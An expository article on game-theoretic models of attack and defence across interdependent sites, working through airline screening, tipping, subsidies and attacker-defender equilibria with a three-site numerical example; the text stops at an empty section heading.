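# Game-theoretic models of attack and defence across interdependent sites

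## Sites, defenders, attackers and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One branch deals with security where defenders are interdependent. Airlines, power companies and computer network operators each guard their own property, but a breach at one can spread to the rest. The models predict how much protection the defenders will buy, where an attacker will strike, and how much damage to expect.

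Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) introduced the problem through airline baggage. An airline can screen every bag that its own passengers check in, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz point out in *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) that the volume of traffic makes it impractical to screen those as well. An unscreened bag from one airline can therefore destroy another airline's plane. The bomb that brought down Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag transferred from another airline, so scanners at Pan Am's own check-in desks would not have caught it.

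Airlines still rely on one another's screening, sometimes by design. In October 2026 United Airlines began a pilot of One Stop Security, a programme of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), on its daily flight from Sydney to San Francisco. Connecting passengers screened in Sydney skip the second check on arrival, according to Newsroom America's *United Becomes First U.S. Airline to Launch TSA One Stop Security* (2026). TSA's *‘One Stop Security’ Pilot Program Aims to Simplify International Travel* explains that their checked bags also skip rescreening if the foreign airport meets standards that the agency considers comparable to its own. The safety of a domestic flight out of San Francisco then depends partly on screening done in Sydney.

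### The parts of a model

A *site* is any place or system that someone can attack and someone can defend, such as an airline, a substation or a computer network. *Direct risk* is the probability that an attack aimed at an undefended site damages that site. *Transfer risk* is the probability that an attack entering at one site damages another. Transfer risk between two sites can be higher in one direction than in the other. For example, a small regional carrier that hands most of its bags to a large one may pose a serious danger to it and face almost none in return.

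*Capacity* is how much defence is available, and its unit varies between models. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) measures it in guards, such as air marshals or police dog teams. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender a budget for sensors, with further limits on computing load and false alarms. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender protects a single AI system, and capacity is the rate at which the defender finds and repairs weaknesses.

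Defenders rarely have enough capacity to protect every site at once, so they often rotate it. A site's *coverage* is the probability that a monitor or other protection is in place there when an attack comes. Suppose a defender with two monitors tosses a fair coin each morning, guarding sites A and B on heads and B and C on tails. Coverage is then 0.5 at A, 1 at B and 0.5 at C. These add up to two, the number of monitors.

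The attacker's *aggression* is how ready and able the attacker is to strike. Chan and colleagues give the attacker a cost for each site targeted and cap the number of simultaneous attacks, at one in most of their work. Lin and colleagues specify what the attacker gains by reaching each target undetected. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes both sides by their budgets. These measures are not interchangeable. Against a fixed defence, lowering the cost of an attack can draw in an attacker who had stayed away, but it makes no difference to one who was going to strike anyway. Allowing a second attack can affect an attacker who was already going to strike, but it does not draw in one who had stayed away.

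*Expected harm* is the sum, over all sites, of each loss from attack multiplied by its probability. It excludes the cost of defence, so a defender can reduce expected harm to zero and still be worse off if the protection costs more than the damage it prevents.

### Three sites

We use a small example throughout, with three sites, A, B and C, that would each lose 100 in a successful attack. Each site has a direct risk of 0.5. An attack that enters at A also has a 0.2 probability of reaching B and a 0.2 probability of reaching C, but attacks do not spread from B or C. These numbers are *synthetic inputs*, invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

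To find the expected harm from an attack on an undefended site, multiply each risk that starts there by the loss at the place where the damage would fall, and add up. In symbols, with $p_i$ for the direct risk at site $i$, $q_{ij}$ for the transfer risk from $i$ to $j$, and $L$ for the loss:

$$H_i = p_i L_i + \sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij} L_j$$

For A this gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 90. For B or C only the first term remains, so the total is 50.

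| Attack enters at | Expected harm at A | Expected harm at B | Expected harm at C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The risks that start at A add up to 0.9, so an attack on A has a 0.1 chance of failing everywhere. In the model of Chan and colleagues, the source of the formula, these risks cannot add up to more than 1 because an attack damages at most one site. That assumption fits a suitcase bomb, which can destroy only one plane, better than a computer virus, which can damage the machine it enters and then move on to the next.

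The example also assumes that a defended site stops any attack that enters there, so the attack does no damage there and doesn't spread. But defence does nothing against an attack that arrives from another site, just as an airline's scanners miss transferred bags. Protecting B therefore leaves the harm from an attack at A at 90, while protecting A half the time reduces it to 45. Chan and colleagues also allow for defences that block some transfers, which they consider more realistic for vaccination and computer security.

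An attack at A causes a total loss of 90, of which 40 falls on B and C. If A's owner counts only A's losses, stopping that attack is worth 50 to the owner and 90 to the three sites together. The difference is an *externality*, an effect of one defender's choice on others that the defender neither bears nor benefits from. Here protecting A benefits the other sites, and defenders who ignore such benefits tend to invest too little. Protection can also harm others. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes defenders whose investments push the attacker towards one another, which gives each a reason to invest too much.

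### What counts as a solution

Once a model has its sites, risks and costs, the usual prediction of what players will do is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In an example from Kunreuther and Heal, two airlines each stand to lose 1,000. The direct risk is 0.1, the transfer risk is 0.2, and screening costs 95. If neither airline screens, each has an expected cost of 280. An airline that starts screening alone pays 95 and still faces an expected loss of 200 from the other's bags, for a total of 295. Neither airline gains by screening alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium for neither to screen.

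This equilibrium is a poor one, because if both airlines screened, each would pay 95 and face no risk. The *price of anarchy* measures this waste by dividing the total cost when defenders act separately by the lowest total cost that joint planning could achieve. Here it is 560 divided by 190, or about 2.9. Unlike expected harm, it includes the cost of defence. Both airlines screening is also an equilibrium in this game. When there are several equilibria, Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan follow the convention of using the worst one to calculate the price of anarchy in *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*.

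Other games have no equilibrium if the players must stick to fixed choices. Lin and colleagues give a minimal example with two separate routes, each leading to its own target, and a defender who has one perfect sensor. The attacker may take either route or both, and gains 3 on an unwatched route but loses 1 on the watched one. With the sensor fixed on one route, the attacker uses only the other, so the defender does better by moving the sensor there, and the attacker then switches routes. An equilibrium exists if the defender can use a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If the defender watches each route half the time, each is worth 1 to the attacker on average, so the attacker tries both. The defender then catches exactly one intrusion wherever the sensor is, and cannot gain by changing the probabilities. John Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium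 of this kind when the number of possible choices is finite, as it is here.

So far everybody has chosen without seeing what the others chose. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium* the defender commits first, and the attacker sees the commitment and responds. Commitment alone can benefit the player who makes it, as Korzhyk and colleagues show with an abstract game of two players who have two actions each. When both move at once, the first player has an action that is better whatever the second does. The second player anticipates this action and replies to it, and the first gets 1. If the first player (the leader) can instead commit openly to playing each action half the time, the second (the follower) is indifferent between its two replies and switches to the other one, and the leader gets 2.5 on average. This result assumes that an indifferent follower picks the reply that suits the leader. The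 assumption is fairly harmless, because a slight shift in the probabilities would make the follower prefer that reply. Under the same assumption, committing first never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, because the leader can always commit to the Nash strategy.

Exact equilibria can be hard to compute in large networks, so researchers often settle for an *approximate equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than a small stated amount by changing only their own strategy. If the price of screening in the two-airline example rises from 95 to 102, either airline can save 2 by stopping while the other still screens, because it replaces a cost of 102 with an expected loss of 100. Joint screening is then no longer a Nash equilibrium, but it is an approximate one with a tolerance of 2. That tolerance is small compared with a loss of 1,000, but rather large for predicting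 whether an airline will screen.

### Three choices that separate the models

Models with the same sites and risks can lead to opposite recommendations because they differ in how attacks arise, who decides on defence, and what the attacker can see.

| Work | How attacks arise | Who defends | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunreuther and Heal | By chance | Each airline for itself | No attacker in the model |
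| Chan and colleagues | By design | Each site for itself | Nothing |
| Korzhyk and colleagues | By design | One defender | The probabilities, or nothing |
| Lin and colleagues | By design | One defender | Nothing, the actual placement, or the probabilities |
| Majumdar and Chavan | By design | One defender | The investment in discovery and repair |

Laszka and colleagues found that most models with several defenders treat attackers as an outside threat with fixed probabilities. In the three-site example, if a single attack is equally likely to enter at each site, expected harm with no defence is the average of 90, 50 and 50, or about 63. A monitor fixed permanently at A reduces it to about 33. If the attacker instead knows about the monitor and picks the site where an attack does the most damage, expected harm is 90 without the monitor and falls only to 50 with it, because the attacker moves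 to B or C.

Chan and colleagues see another advantage in modelling the attacker. Deliberate attacks are rare, so their probability is hard to estimate, but a model with an attacker produces that probability as an output. However, the modeller must now supply the attacker's aims and costs. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that defenders generally do not know these exactly either, so some guesswork remains.

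A single defender in charge of all three sites must decide where to put limited capacity, and would protect A first because that prevents the most harm. This defender bears every loss, so there is no externality. With three separate owners, each loses 50 if its own site is attacked, so A's own losses do not show that it is the site that most needs protection. Much of the work on several defenders is about using taxes, rules or agreements to bring the owners' choices closer to those of a single defender.

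The attacker's information matters most when the defender randomises. Lin and colleagues analyse the same network under three assumptions about what the attacker sees before choosing a route: nothing, the actual position of the sensors, or only the probabilities with which the defender places them. The defender has a reason to randomise only if the attacker must act before learning the actual placement. Otherwise the defender's expected result is an average over fixed placements, which cannot be better than the best of them. In the three-site example with one monitor, an attacker who sees the monitor's position will always find an unguarded site and cause expected harm of at least 50.

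Defenders seldom know whether an attacker has observed their defence. Undercover officers are hard to spot, and surveillance takes time and money, so some attackers will strike without it. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker who watches the defence for long enough can learn its probabilities and respond to them without knowing what the defender values. An attacker who sees nothing has to deduce the defence from the defender's losses and gains, which they consider a much harder assumption to justify in practice.

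## Investment when attacks come by chance

In the game that Kunreuther and Heal introduced, bombs arrive with fixed probabilities, much as fires do, and there is no attacker. Each site decides only whether to pay for protection. Sites still underinvest, because the benefit each one gets from protection depends on whether the others have protected themselves.

### Two sites

Investing costs a site $c$ and removes its direct risk, $p$, but not the transfer risk from the other site, $q$. A successful attack costs the site $L$, and a site can suffer that loss only once, just as a plane can be destroyed only once. The table gives Kunreuther and Heal's expected costs to site 1 for each combination of choices, and those for site 2 are the mirror image.

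| | Site 2 invests | Site 2 does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 invests | $c$ | $c + qL$ |
| Site 1 does not invest | $pL$ | $pL + (1-p)qL$ |

The factor $(1-p)$ appears in the last cell because a transferred bomb adds to site 1's losses only if none of the site's own bags has already destroyed the plane.

If site 2 invests, site 1 saves money by investing whenever $c$ is below $pL$. If site 2 does not invest, the condition is stricter:

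$$c + qL < pL + (1-p)qL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < p(1-q)L$$

If investing costs less than $p(1-q)L$, it is a *dominant strategy*, the better choice whatever the other site does. If it costs more than $pL$, not investing is dominant. Between the two thresholds, each site does better by matching the other, so "both invest" and "neither invests" are both Nash equilibria.

The published version of the paper swaps the two risks in the earlier airline example, giving a direct risk of 0.2 and a transfer risk of 0.1. The loss is still 1,000, and investing costs 185, which lies between the thresholds of 180 and 200. If both sites invest, each bears 185, and a site that dropped out alone would bear 200. If neither invests, each bears 280, and a site that invested alone would bear 285. As before, neither site gains by changing its choice alone, so both outcomes are equilibria. Laboratory experiments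 are needed to find out which one people reach.

Varying the cost while keeping the same risks gives four cases:

| Cost of investing | What the sites do | Cheapest for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both invest | Both invest |
| 180 to 200 | Both invest, or neither does | Both invest |
| 200 to 280 | Neither invests | Both invest |
| Above 280 | Neither invests | Neither invests |

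If investing costs between 180 and 200, site 1 wants to invest if it is convinced that site 2 will, so an assurance from site 2 can be enough. Between 200 and 280, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sites would gain if both invested, but each saves money by not investing whatever the other does, so a non-binding promise to invest has no effect.

The range of costs with two equilibria is narrow. Its width is $pqL$, a fraction $q$ of $pL$. The range is visible in the example because the transfer risk is 0.1 per trip. If that risk were one in a million, the sites would face a coordination problem only if the cost of screening were within a millionth of the expected direct loss. The range that produces a prisoner's dilemma is much less sensitive, and if both risks shrink in proportion, it still runs from $pL$ to about $1.5pL$. For rare attacks, the more likely problem is therefore that sites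 have no reason to invest even when the others do.

### More than two sites

With $n$ identical sites, let $X$ be the expected loss that reaches a site from all the others when none of them invests. A site will then invest alone only if

$$c < p(L - X)$$

A site gains less by investing as $X$ grows, because protection helps only if no harm arrives from other sites, which becomes less likely as the number of unprotected sites increases.

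How fast this happens depends on what spreads. In a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others. The chance of escaping infection from $n-1$ unprotected machines is $(1-q)^{n-1}$, so the threshold for investing alone is $p(1-q)^{n-1}L$. With the numbers above, it falls from 180 for two machines to 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. A bomb in a suitcase can destroy only one plane, so Kunreuther and Heal divide each airline's transfer risk among the other airlines. The threshold then barely changes, rising from 180 for two airlines to 180.9 for ten and staying below 181 for any number.

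Fire in a block of flats lies between these cases. Heal's insurance agent told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below. The risk a resident faces from other flats therefore depends on how many unprotected ones are within that range, not on the size of the building.

Models need not divide the transfer risk. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives every pair of airlines its own transfer risk, so each additional airline that does not invest lowers the threshold for the rest. *Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game* (Zhuang and Bier, 2005) finds a similar effect when attacks arrive over time. In its example, with more than 2,451 sites, no site would invest unless others did. As long as some other site is unprotected, protection only delays the loss, because an attack will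 eventually get through. That delay is worth little to a site that barely discounts the future.

Identical sites all make the same choice in equilibrium, at least when investment is all-or-nothing. If one site invested and another did not, the one that had not invested would face fewer unprotected neighbours, and so would have even more reason to invest than the one that had. Sites with different costs can make different choices. In the two-site example, one site invests and the other does not if the first site's cost is below 180 and the second's is above 200.

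These results also depend on protection being partial. A fully effective vaccine protects against infection from any source, and El Al had similar protection because it screened transferred bags as well as its own. In a 2004 paper that generalises the model, Kunreuther and Heal show that when protection is complete, each site's investment makes investing less worthwhile for the others. In the two-site example, if protection costs between 200 and 280, exactly one site would invest when protection is complete, and neither would when it is partial.

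### Tipping

When one site's investment makes others want to invest, a few sites that invest may lead all the rest to do the same. Kunreuther and Heal call this *tipping*, a term they take from the economist Thomas Schelling. In their example, each of three airlines would lose 1,000 in an explosion.

| | Airlines 1 and 2, each | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of investing | 85 | 200 |
| Direct risk | 0.1 | 0.2 |
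| Transfer risk to each other airline | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Threshold for investing alone | 63 | 162 |
| Expected cost if nobody invests | 433 | 352 |
| Expected cost if all invest | 85 | 200 |

Every airline's cost is above its threshold, so nobody invests. If a regulator makes airline 3 invest, the thresholds of the other two rise from 63 to 90, and both invest voluntarily. Investing alone raises airline 3's expected cost from 352 to 390, so a payment of more than 38 would also persuade it to invest. Paying all three airlines on the same basis would take 82. Airlines 1 and 2 each save 348 when everyone invests, so they could easily fund the payment to airline 3.

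Sometimes the others follow one at a time, which Kunreuther and Heal call *cascading*. If airline 2's cost were 95, airline 3's investment would at first lead only airline 1 to invest. Airline 2 would then face no transferred risk, so its threshold would rise to 100 and it would invest too.

A group of sites $M$ can tip the rest if its investment lifts every other site's threshold above that site's cost. Writing $X_j(M)$ for the expected loss transferred to site $j$ when only the group invests, the condition is

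$$c_j < p_j\bigl(L - X_j(M)\bigr) \quad \text{for every site } j \text{ outside } M$$

Heal and Kunreuther prove that if each site poses the same risk to all the others, the smallest such group consists of the sites that impose the largest externalities. In the 2004 paper they add that the cheapest group to persuade is always a smallest one, but their proof shows only that every member of the cheapest group is necessary. That group need not be the smallest, because two sites nearly willing to invest can be cheaper to persuade than one dangerous site that is far from willing.

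Tipping also requires that a second attack on a site does less additional damage than the first. If losses were additive, a site would save $pL$ by investing regardless of what the others did, so no group of other sites could change its decision.

### Subsidies and mistakes

In the ten-airline version of the two-site example, with a cost of 185, an airline wants to invest as long as no more than six of the other nine are unprotected. Subsidising three airlines is therefore enough to get all ten to invest. Each of the three needs a subsidy of a little over 4, the difference between the cost and the threshold of 180.9.

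By the same arithmetic, if all but six airlines invest and those six fail to do so by mistake, the others keep investing, but a seventh mistake makes it cheaper for them to stop too. Suppose $k$ unprotected sites among $n$ identical ones are enough to make the rest stop investing. Zhuang and Bier prove that giving $n-k$ sites free protection then guarantees that every site that avoids mistakes will invest, however many others err. If fewer sites are subsidised, joint investment becomes less likely to survive as mistakes become more likely.

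Zhuang and Bier would give the free protection to the sites least willing to invest, since the more willing ones will then invest on their own. Heal and Kunreuther would start with the sites that endanger others most. The advice differs because Zhuang and Bier's sites all pose the same danger and differ only in how heavily they discount the future. A regulator dealing with real airlines would have to weigh both an airline's willingness to invest and the danger it poses to others.

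### Computing the equilibria

*Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, by Kearns and Ortiz, gives a procedure for finding one equilibrium of the sites' investment decisions in time that grows with the square of the number of sites. The procedure first checks whether "all invest" or "none invest" is an equilibrium. If neither is, some sites must have a dominant strategy. The procedure fixes those sites' choices and repeats the check on the remaining sites until it reaches an equilibrium. If each site poses an equal risk to all the others, a second algorithm efficiently finds every equilibrium, including those in which some sites invest and others do not.

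A regulator may know that certain airlines will invest and certain others will not, and want to know whether the remaining airlines' choices can complete an equilibrium. Kearns and Ortiz prove that this harder problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the number of sites grows. It remains NP-complete even if each site directly endangers at most three others and all nonzero transfer risks are equal. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to solve.

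Kearns and Ortiz also simulated tipping among 122 airlines, using 35,362 flight reservations made on a single day in August 2002. They set the transfer risk between each pair of airlines in proportion to the number of passengers changing from one to the other. Each simulated airline started with a random level of investment and adjusted it in small steps to reduce its expected cost. The smaller airlines settled on full investment, while the 13 busiest settled on none because they received so many transferred bags. When Kearns and Ortiz fixed the three busiest at full investment, all the others moved to full investment too.

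The reservation data are real, but the direct risk of 0.01 and the *cost-to-loss ratio* of 0.009 (the price of protection divided by the loss from a successful attack) are synthetic. Kearns and Ortiz hope that the direct risk is unrealistically high and argue that only the relationship between the parameters matters, but the threshold formula suggests otherwise. With these values, an airline declines to invest only if its chance of losing a plane to a transferred bag is above 10%. If transfer risks were close to realistic, every airline would invest unprompted, leaving none to be tipped into investing by the others.

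### Other ways of combining efforts

In Kunreuther and Heal's game, a site that invests always removes its own direct risk. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studies games in which a site's safety depends on how its effort combines or compares with everyone else's. Sites can also insure themselves, for instance by keeping backups, which reduces only their own losses. The table shows the results for identical sites when protection costs less than both insurance and the expected loss.

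| What determines safety | Sites acting separately | A joint planner |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort: the average across sites | Rarely protect if there are many sites | Has every site protect fully |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort | Match one another at one of many effort levels, or all insure | Has every site protect fully |
| Best shot: the highest effort | Each waits for another to protect | Has one site protect fully for all |
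| Weakest target: the least protected site is hit, and the attack always succeeds | No equilibrium in fixed choices | Leaves one site as a decoy |
| Weakest target, but protection can stop the attack | All protect fully | Leaves a decoy, unless protecting every site costs less than insuring the decoy |

In the total-effort game, each site pays for all of its own effort but receives only a fraction of the benefit. If each site has an expected loss of 200 and full protection costs it 185, each of two sites would get back only 100 from protecting fully, so neither would do it. With ten sites, each would get back only 20. A planner would still have every site protect fully, because each would then avoid a loss of 200 at a cost of 185.

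The weakest-link game comes closest to the coordination problem between the two airlines. Full protection by everyone is an equilibrium, but it is fragile. In a large group, even if each site has only a slight chance of letting its protection lapse, at least one very likely will, and the others are then better off insuring. If sites differ, they cannot all protect in equilibrium when even one of them finds insurance cheaper than protection.

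In the weakest-target games, a site is safe if it is slightly better protected than the weakest site, so its effort moves the attack elsewhere. Grossklags and colleagues find that sites usually spend more on protection than a planner would, the reverse of the usual underinvestment. Requiring every site to protect itself fully therefore suits a weakest-link problem, but would waste money where one strong defence could cover every site or a decoy could absorb the attack.

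### Remedies

**Liability.** If sites had to pay for the damage they passed on, they would take it into account. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that a site in the two-site example would then invest at any cost below $(p+q)L$, or 300. But it is hard to prove where an attack came from. Investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103. Courts have also limited this kind of liability. Under the rule in a New York case that Kunreuther and Heal cite, someone who negligently starts a fire owes damages to the owner of the building where it begins, but not to the owners of buildings it spreads to.

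An insurer could reward protection with a lower premium, but an insurer that covers only one airline cannot offer a large enough discount. If the other airline is unprotected, screening reduces the insurer's expected payout by 180, which is less than the 185 that screening costs. A single insurer covering both could require both to invest and take 200 off each premium, but that would need a monopoly or a public scheme. Laszka and colleagues also point out that the users at greatest risk are the most likely to buy insurance, and that people with cover tend to take less care. Kunreuther and Heal warn that this carelessness can eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone invests.

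**Fines and subsidies.** In the two-site example, a fine for not investing or a subsidy for investing would make each site invest whatever the other did, provided it was just over 5. If the fine works, nobody pays it, whereas the government must pay the subsidy. If investing cost 250, the fine or subsidy would have to exceed 70. To set the amount, the regulator must know each site's costs and risks, and setting it too low can leave every site unprotected. Zhuang and Bier's calculations suggest that giving every site free protection minimises total cost if a third party can provide it more cheaply than the sites can, but they could not prove this.

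When the cost of investing lies between the two thresholds, a rule requiring every site to invest leaves them all better off, because each can count on the others. Private inspectors working with insurers could check compliance, but the inspectors' own incentives are a weak point. Laszka and colleagues describe how developers of security products hire the firms that certify them, which lets products of doubtful quality pass.

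**Agreements among the sites.** The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, could require its members to screen their bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that do not. The TSA's One Stop Security programme already relies on a similar condition. An agreement is easiest when each airline would want to screen if the others did. If screening costs too much for that, Kunreuther and Heal expect airlines to resist the requirement and ask the government to pay, which they say airlines had already done. Direct payments, like the one that would persuade airline 3 to screen, also give each beneficiary a reason to let the others pay.

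### Fixed probabilities

Every calculation with $p$ and $q$ assumes that investment has no effect on how often attacks occur or where they begin. Chan and colleagues describe the source of risk as a fixed randomised strategy, in effect an attacker who never reacts. This assumption is reasonable for fires, and perhaps for viruses that spread indiscriminately, but it fits terrorism badly because terrorists can turn to whichever site is still unprotected. Heal and Kunreuther presume, for example, that the Pan Am bombers started from Malta because security there was weak.

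They therefore extend the model so that the direct risk at unprotected sites rises as other sites invest. This makes tipping easier, since a site that holds out becomes a more likely target. But they assume how the risk shifts instead of deriving it from the attacker's goals. When attacks can shift, an airline that screens its bags makes other airlines safer from those bags but also makes the next attack more likely to start at one of them. A model with fixed probabilities includes only the first effect.

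## When an attacker chooses which site to strike

Attacks shift between sites because an attacker decides where to strike, so Chan and colleagues add one to Kunreuther and Heal's game. In their *interdependent defense game*, each site decides whether to pay for protection and the attacker decides which site to strike, if any, all without first seeing the others' choices. In *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security at the Level of Autonomous Systems* (2017), Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz later published the proofs and studied how hard the equilibria are to compute.

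### Costs and payoffs

In Kunreuther and Heal's game, the direct risk $p$ combines the chance that somebody attacks with the chance that the attack succeeds. Chan and colleagues separate the two. Their $p_i$ and $q_{ij}$ apply only once the attacker has attacked site $i$, and the equilibrium determines the probability of an attack.

Let $b_i$ be 1 if the attacker strikes site $i$ and 0 if not, and let $r_i$ be the probability that site $i$ suffers damage from an attack that entered elsewhere. The site's expected cost is

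$$\begin{cases} c_i + \alpha_i r_i L_i & \text{if it invests} \\ \bigl[b_i p_i + (1 - b_i p_i)\,r_i\bigr] L_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The new parameter $\alpha_i$ is the probability that a transferred attack gets past the site's protection. It is 1 for an airline whose scanners miss all transferred bags, and 0 for a person with a fully effective vaccine.

The attacker gains the sum of all the sites' losses, excluding what they spend on protection, and pays an attack cost, $k_i$, to strike site $i$. An attack on a protected site achieves nothing and still costs $k_i$. If protection never blocks transfers, an attack on an unprotected site is worth $H_i - k_i$, where $H_i$ is the expected harm from an attack that enters there. In the three-site example, with an attack cost of 9, this is 81 at A and 41 at B or C.

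Chan and colleagues make three assumptions. Protection costs less than the expected direct loss, $p_iL_i$, so a site that knew it was the target would invest in protection. Striking an unprotected site is worth the cost to the attacker, even if every other site has invested. The attacker can strike only one site at a time.

### Why fixed choices are unstable

The game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so the attacker has to randomise. If the attacker were certain to strike a particular site, that site would invest in protection, and the attacker would be paying for an attack that achieves nothing. If the attacker were certain to stay away, no site would invest, and every site would be worth striking.

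This argument holds only if protection works completely. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023), in *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*, analyse a game devised by Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta in which each site chooses its probability of stopping an attack, and each further increase costs more than the last. Suppose one site is worth 10 to the attacker, no other is worth more than 5, and the most valuable site finds it worthwhile to stop only half of the attacks. The attacker can then strike that site every time, and no other site needs to spend anything. The attacker has to randomise only if the most valuable site's own defence would make another site more attractive.

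### Solving for the probabilities

Chan and colleagues solve their game completely for the case where protection does not stop transfers, so that $\alpha_i = 1$ at every site. Let $y_i$ be the probability that the attacker strikes site $i$, and $x_i$ the probability that the site invests.

A site that invests pays $c_i$ and avoids an expected direct loss of $y_i p_i L_i$. Its risk from transfers is the same either way, so it compares only those two amounts. It is indifferent when the probability of a strike equals

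$$y_i = \frac{c_i}{p_i L_i}$$

This *break-even probability* is the site's cost-to-loss ratio divided by its direct risk. The site always invests if the attacker strikes with a higher probability and never invests if the probability is lower.

A site's decision to invest in protection no longer depends on what the other sites choose. When attacks were random, protection was worth less to an airline if a bomb transferred from another airline might destroy its plane anyway. Here there is only one bomb, so if it enters at the airline's own check-in desk, none can arrive from elsewhere. One site's investment therefore cannot tip another into investing.

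For the attacker, striking site $i$ is worth $(1-x_i)H_i - k_i$ on average. An attacker who sometimes stays away must find striking and staying away equally good, so this has to be zero:

$$x_i = 1 - \frac{k_i}{H_i}$$

In the three-site example, let protection cost 10. Each site has an expected direct loss of 50, so the break-even probability is 0.2 everywhere.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from a strike if the site never invests | 90 | 50 | 50 |
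| Probability that the attacker strikes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the site invests | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Expected harm from a strike in equilibrium | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The attacker stays away with the remaining probability of 0.4. A strike on any site does 9 of expected harm, equal to the attacker's cost of striking, so total expected harm is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. If A invested with probability below 0.90, striking A would be profitable and the attacker would strike it every time, but then A would always want to invest. If the attacker struck A with probability above 0.2, A would invest every time and the attacker would lose 9 on each attempt.

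Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's costs. If protection cost 12 instead of 10, the sites would invest exactly as often as before, and the attacker would strike each of them with probability 0.24. If the attack cost fell from 9 to 4.5, the attacker would strike no more often, but A would invest with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.91. The model's attack probability is the one that would leave the sites indifferent between investing and not investing, so it is a poor guide to what a known group of attackers will do.

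### When protection is expensive or sites are many

The solution so far requires the break-even probabilities to add up to less than 1. In the example they add up to 0.6.

If they add up to exactly 1, the attacker always strikes somewhere, and there are infinitely many equilibria. In the example, this happens if protection costs 16⅔. A's probability of investing can then range from 0.44 to 0.90, and B's and C's rise with it from 0 to 0.82. The case is a curiosity because it disappears if one site is added or removed.

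If they add up to more than 1, the attacker cannot strike every site often enough to make it consider investing, and concentrates on the best targets. Chan and colleagues expect this to be the usual case when there are many sites. Their algorithm finds the equilibrium as follows:

1. Rank the sites by $H_i - k_i$, the value of striking them when they are unprotected.
2. Go down the list, adding up the break-even probabilities, until the total reaches 1. Call the site where this happens the marginal site.
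3. Have the attacker strike each site above the marginal one with its break-even probability, and the marginal site with whatever probability is left.
4. Have each site above the marginal one invest just often enough that striking it is worth no more than striking the marginal site.
5. Leave the marginal site and all those below it without protection. The attacker ignores the ones below.

Suppose protection in the example costs 30, so that each site's break-even probability is 0.6. A is the most attractive target, with a value of 81. Adding B brings the sum of the break-even probabilities to 1.2, which exceeds 1, so B is the marginal site, with a value of 41. The attacker strikes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A invests with probability 0.44, which lowers the value of striking A to 41, and B and C never invest. Since B and C are equally attractive, the attacker could also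 divide the 0.4 between them in any way. Without such ties, the equilibrium is unique.

The slowest step is the sorting, which takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ sites, so even a network of many thousands is easy to solve. In the solution, if every site's break-even probability is at least 0.05 and there are no ties, the attacker strikes at most 20 sites, however large the network, and the defender leaves the rest unprotected.

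### Why A invests more than B

A and B have the same loss, direct risk and cost of protection. A invests more often than B, even though it bears none of the harm that it passes on. Chan and colleagues describe this as an implicit form of cooperation among selfish sites. If sites differ only in how many others they endanger, those that endanger more invest more often.

This happens because the attacker counts the damage at B and C, which makes A the better target unless A invests more often. In the example the effect is as strong as it could be. A single owner of all three sites who moved at the same time as the attacker would have the same equilibrium probabilities of investing, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.82, since no others leave the attacker indifferent. But that owner would count the full harm of 90 from a strike on A, so A's break-even probability would be 10/90, and the attacker would strike A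 with probability 0.11 instead of 0.20. The total cost of protection and damage would be 30, compared with 30.8 for separate owners.

This cooperation is weak, though. In equilibrium A is indifferent between investing and not investing, so it has no reason to invest with probability 0.90 rather than 0.50, and it would lose nothing by cutting back unless the attacker found out. A probability of 0.90 is easy to interpret for bag screening, which an airline can do on nine days out of ten, chosen at random. But an airline either buys a scanner or doesn't, so for a purchase like that, 0.90 is better read as the attacker's degree of belief that A has one.

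### An attacker with one target in mind

A's extra investment depends on the attacker valuing losses at all sites. If the attacker cared only about damage at the site struck, each of the three sites would be worth 50 to the attacker and would invest with probability 0.82. The expected harm from a strike on A would then be 16.2 instead of 9.

In Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński's game, the attacker moves a bomb or a package of drugs through a network to a chosen target and gains only that target's value. Any site along the way can intercept it. They call a site a *linker* if it has no direct connection to the attacker and all its neighbours are more valuable than it is. To reach a linker, the attacker must first get through one of those neighbours, and would do better to stop there. So the attacker never targets a linker, and the linker spends nothing on protection, even if it is the only route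 to more valuable sites. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński point out that defenders who could coordinate might well protect it.

Which result applies depends on the attacker's aims. Chan and colleagues' assumption suits a terrorist who wants to do as much damage as possible, while the other game better fits a smuggler with a particular destination.

### An attacker who looks first

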